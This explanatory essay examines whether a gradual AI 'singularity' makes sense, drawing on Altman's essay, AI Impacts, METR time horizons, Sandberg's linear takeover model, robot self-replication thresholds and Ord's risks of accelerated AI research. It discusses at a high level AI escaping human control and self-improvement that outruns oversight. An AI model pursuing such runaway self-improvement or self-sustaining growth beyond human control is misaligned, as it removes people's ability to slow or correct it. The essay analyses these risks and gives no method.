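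A defender of gradual singularities can agree with Shalizi and claim that AI will bring another change as large as the Industrial Revolution. This claim is coherent and far from trivial, but the change would no longer be unprecedented, so we could use what we know about the earlier case to judge the claim. For instance, the first industrial country took generations to change, which gives some reason to expect the change from AI to take years or decades, even if its effects are enormous.

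A change can be real without a clear starting point. Nobody can name the second when evening becomes night, but night is still different from day. Britain was mostly agricultural in 1700 and industrial in 1900, even if historians can't agree on when the Industrial Revolution began.

Gradual change can include a turning point if it is faster than what came before. Steady exponential growth has no turning point, because its percentage growth rate is constant. Altman's essay describes an "exponential" and "one smooth curve", which fits steady exponential growth, but also says that the rate of progress will keep accelerating. Only the claim about acceleration gives a reason to single out a period.

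The feeling that each step is ordinary is weak evidence either way. In a comment on Felten's post at CITP, Kevin Kenny explained that people notice proportional changes. A clerk might need a minute for a ledger entry by hand, a couple of seconds with an adding machine, and a hundredth of a second with a punched-card machine. Those are huge improvements, but adding another hundred operations a second to a modern computer isn't noticeable. People who have just seen a tenfold improvement may therefore find the next tenfold improvement unremarkable, even though it adds ten times as much.

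The claim that we are already in the singularity also depends on what happens later, so Altman's July announcement was partly a forecast. If AI progress levelled off in 2027, historians would probably describe 2026 as a good year for software rather than the start of a singularity.

### Measuring a jump in years

The research group AI Impacts measures how sudden a change is by finding the past trend in some quantity, such as the length of the longest bridge, and calculating how many years of progress at the old rate arrived at once. If a quantity doubles every ten years and a new invention is four times better than the trend predicts, the jump equals two doublings, or 20 years of progress.

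AI Impacts searched the history of technology and found ten events that clearly produced a jump in at least one quantity equal to more than a century of progress at the previous rate. It also found 53 smaller or less certain jumps. One of the ten events was the opening of the George Washington Bridge in 1931. Its main span was 1,067 metres, and the previous record, set two years earlier, was 564 metres. Another was the atomic bomb. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki released about 4,500 times as much energy as its own weight of TNT, while the best earlier explosives were at most about twice as powerful as TNT. An increase that large would have taken thousands of years at the previous rate.

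The size of a jump is a poor measure of its importance. The bridge was more than a century ahead of the trend, but it didn't change the course of history. Whether there is a jump at all also depends on which quantity is measured. The first atomic bombs were a huge leap in energy per kilogram, but they were probably no cheaper than TNT with the same explosive energy.

METR's time horizons, the length of task that AI can complete, provide a recent case. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes, and Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours two and a half months later. At the doubling time METR had measured, 131 days, that gain should have taken about five months, so it came about two and a half months early. Even if Opus 4.6's horizon was 66 hours, the top of METR's very wide margin of error, the gain came only about 13 months early.

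By this measure, one of the year's most striking advances was hardly a jump. But the old rate was already extremely fast, and the measure only detects departures from it. If AI ability doubled every day, it would grow a thousandfold every ten days, yet the measure would record no jump. AI Impacts' method is good for testing claims of sudden change, but it can't refute Altman, who expects a smooth curve.

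### A test based on growth rates

In a comment under Felten's post at CITP, Paul Christiano suggested a criterion that a gradual change can meet. Christiano asked whether economic growth could reach 10 per cent or even 100 per cent a year, and wrote that if growth rates rose very much, "most people would count that as a singularity". Christiano also expected growth to slow eventually, so a singularity in this sense does not require infinite growth.

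An economy growing at 3 per cent a year doubles in about 23 years. At 10 per cent it takes a little over seven years, and at 100 per cent it takes one. Growth can rise slowly from one rate to another. Suppose world growth starts at 3 per cent and increases by half a percentage point every year. After 14 years it reaches 10 per cent, and the economy is 2.3 times its original size, compared with 1.5 times if growth had stayed at 3 per cent. No year differs much from the one before, so AI Impacts' method would show no large jump, but the world would pass the lower of Christiano's thresholds.

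This test would also count the Industrial Revolution, since Christiano's figures for population growth include a rise from 0.1 to 1 per cent a year. That seems acceptable if one agrees with Shalizi. The 10 per cent threshold is also a problem because China's economy grew at close to that rate for about three decades, and few people called it a singularity. China was catching up with technology that already existed elsewhere, so the test should probably apply to the whole world or to the countries with the most advanced technology.

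Altman's version of the singularity might fail the test even if it happened. In the December interview that Sanders describes, Altman called AI "massively deflationary" and said that GDP might go down while quality of life rose a lot. A cheap pill that ended the common cold, for example, would help billions of people but add little to GDP. Statisticians adjust for falling prices, but they have trouble valuing things that are new or free. Someone who makes Altman's argument therefore needs another measure, such as years of healthy life or how long people have to work to buy what they need, because otherwise neither a rise nor a fall in GDP would count against the claim.

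### A straight line that crosses the human range

A gradual improvement can have sudden effects if it passes a fixed level that matters. Sandberg's model of machines that improve by a fixed amount each year is one such case, which he calls a linear takeover. Human intelligence stays constant, while machine intelligence, Y, follows a straight line:

Y = a + b × t

Suppose machines start at zero and gain one point a year. Human ability averages 100 points, with a standard deviation of 2, so about two-thirds of people score between 98 and 102.

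| Year | Machine ability | Share of people that machines surpass |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | practically none |
| 90 | 90 | practically none |
| 96 | 96 | 2% |
| 98 | 98 | 16% |
| 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 102 | 102 | 84% |
| 104 | 104 | 98% |

Machines improve by the same amount every year, yet they surpass almost nobody in the first 96 years and almost everyone within the next eight. A graph of their ability would be a straight line, but they might have very little effect on employment for almost a century and then cause an upheaval.

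Sandberg also allows that what people notice, and perhaps the machine's effect on the world, may rise exponentially with Y. This would make the later growth more dramatic, but it can't produce a turning point, because an exponential curve has none. The turning point comes from the human range, which is fixed, and narrow compared with the distance machines have to travel.

The model's main weakness is that it treats ability as one number. Seth objects that AI is very good at coding and mathematical proofs but much worse at common sense and at doing things in the physical world. Suppose the economy has ten kinds of work, and machines reach the human average in a new one every five years. Machines would still take about eight years to take over each kind of work, but more than fifty to take over all ten. National statistics would then show a gradual change, even though workers in each field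 experienced a sudden one.

Some kinds of work also depend on others. If a company needs all ten kinds of work to make its product, automating nine may only make the people who do the tenth more valuable. The full effect would then come when machines learned the tenth, which could make the change abrupt again. A defender of the linear takeover therefore has to say how uneven machine abilities are and how much each task depends on the rest.

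### New levels of organisation

Sandberg's list of meanings of "singularity" includes a phase transition, a shift to a new form of organisation. The term comes from physics, where gradual heating can produce a different state of matter. Ice that slowly warms stays solid until it reaches its melting point, then becomes liquid.

The comparable event in biology is what the cybernetician Valentin Turchin called a metasystem transition. Separate units come under shared control and become a larger whole, as when single cells formed many-celled bodies. At first the control does little more than coordinate the units. Later the control improves, and the units specialise and often can't survive alone. Some writers expect humanity, alone or with its machines, to become a superorganism in the same way.

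Sandberg points out that such a transition is undefined unless someone supplies a detailed model of the units. People already specialise, depend on one another and follow instructions from governments and companies, so a loose description fits the present as well as any future. To be testable, a claim of this kind needs to specify:

- what the units are, such as people, companies or AI systems
- what property of the whole will change, and how to measure it
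- what gradual change drives the transition, and at what level it happens
- what people would observe if the transition did not happen

A model can meet some of these requirements without supporting the claim it is used to illustrate. The systems theorist Francis Heylighen expects a global superorganism to emerge, partly because good solutions spread faster as communication improves. According to Sandberg, Heylighen compares this process to a population model in which people and technology speed up each other's growth, so that both approach infinity at a finite date. But the equations describe only population and the level of technology. Even if both grew as predicted, that wouldn't show that people had become parts of one organism.

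A model by the political scientist Rein Taagepera is more specific. It follows population, technology and non-renewable resources, and its behaviour depends on which limit comes first. If resources run out, population levels off and probably falls. If people learn to recycle in time, rapid growth continues until it meets another limit. If population becomes very large while resources are still plentiful, it grows as a double exponential. Taagepera noted that the model never reaches infinity but can switch between these modes very quickly. This is the right kind of claim, because we can measure how close the world is to each limit.

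Elias thinks "technological singularity" is an imprecise term for several continuous changes that have no single cause. He argues that technology has never been fully under human control, but it still depends on people. If everyone disappeared today, data centres would rust, factories would stop and driverless cars would run out of charge. He therefore suggests watching for a different threshold for AI, the point at which technology could maintain and reproduce itself without us.

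A scenario in Altman's essay makes this threshold easy to measure. People build the first million humanoid robots, which then mine the minerals, drive the trucks and run the factories that make more robots. The outcome depends on how many new robots each one produces, on average, before it wears out. If the average is 0.9, a million robots left alone shrink to about 120,000 after 20 robot lifetimes, while at 1.1 they grow to about 6.7 million.

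The number could rise from 0.9 to 1.1 through many small improvements to motors and software, and nobody would notice anything special when it passed 1. Yet technology below 1 dies out without people, while technology above 1 spreads. This is probably the best reply to the objection that a gradual change can't be singular. It doesn't establish when the number would pass 1, though, and robots are still well short of running a whole supply chain. It also doesn't apply to the AI of 2026, which depends on people for its chips and electricity.

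### Does the label matter?

Ord uses "singularity" only in the mathematical sense and remarks that futurists often use it with "an almost mystical undertone". He thinks self-improving AI could be dangerous without producing a singularity in this sense. His example is a one-time tenfold speed-up, which leaves the shape of the curve unchanged.

Several of the dangers Ord lists arise when other things don't speed up along with the research. Suppose AI research becomes ten times as fast while everything else stays the same:

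| What stays the same | Progress in that time, at the old pace |
|---|---|
| A rival is 3 months behind the leading company | 2.5 years |
| A company releases a new model every 4 months | 3.3 years |
| A safety law takes 18 months to pass | 15 years |

The larger gap would make it easier for one company to take everything, and the larger steps between models would give society less chance to learn from the mistakes of moderately powerful ones. Safety research might also fall behind capabilities research. Ord mentions two possible responses, limiting how much capability can increase each month and requiring pauses at certain levels. Regulators could apply either without deciding whether the increase was a singularity.

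Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2025 that AI is a normal technology. They distinguished the invention of AI methods from the development of useful products and from adoption by people and organisations, which is much slower. Electricity took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor later stressed that "normal" did not mean mundane or predictable. They expect AI to have large effects, but over decades and with people still in control.

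Altman's gentle singularity and Narayanan and Kapoor's normal technology might look alike for years. In both, people gradually adopt powerful tools and daily life stays recognisable. The two views differ on whether machines will far surpass people and how long adoption will take. Williams distinguishes three predictions: that AI will soon automate AI research, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world very shortly afterwards. One can accept the first and still side with Narayanan and Kapoor on the third. Axios notes that companies have to redesign how they work and governments have to build expertise, so even a rapid intelligence explosion inside a laboratory could take much longer to affect daily life.

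The word "gentle" can still do harm, because it describes how the change feels from day to day but readers may easily take it as a promise about the outcome. A gradual change can end terribly, and its pace doesn't make the outcome safer. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Altman's essay tries to convince readers that everything will be fine, when by default it won't be.

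The term "event horizon" can mislead in the other direction, because nothing that crosses an event horizon can return. In The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, the commentator Szczerba grants that Altman may be right about a gentler singularity, but sees no evidence of a runaway cycle beyond human control or of a point of no return. Altman's position in December seems closer to Szczerba's view than to the essay. According to Sanders, Altman now wants limits on how fast and how far self-improvement goes, and expects to be able to relax them as people get smarter. Such limits can work only if people can still slow the process.
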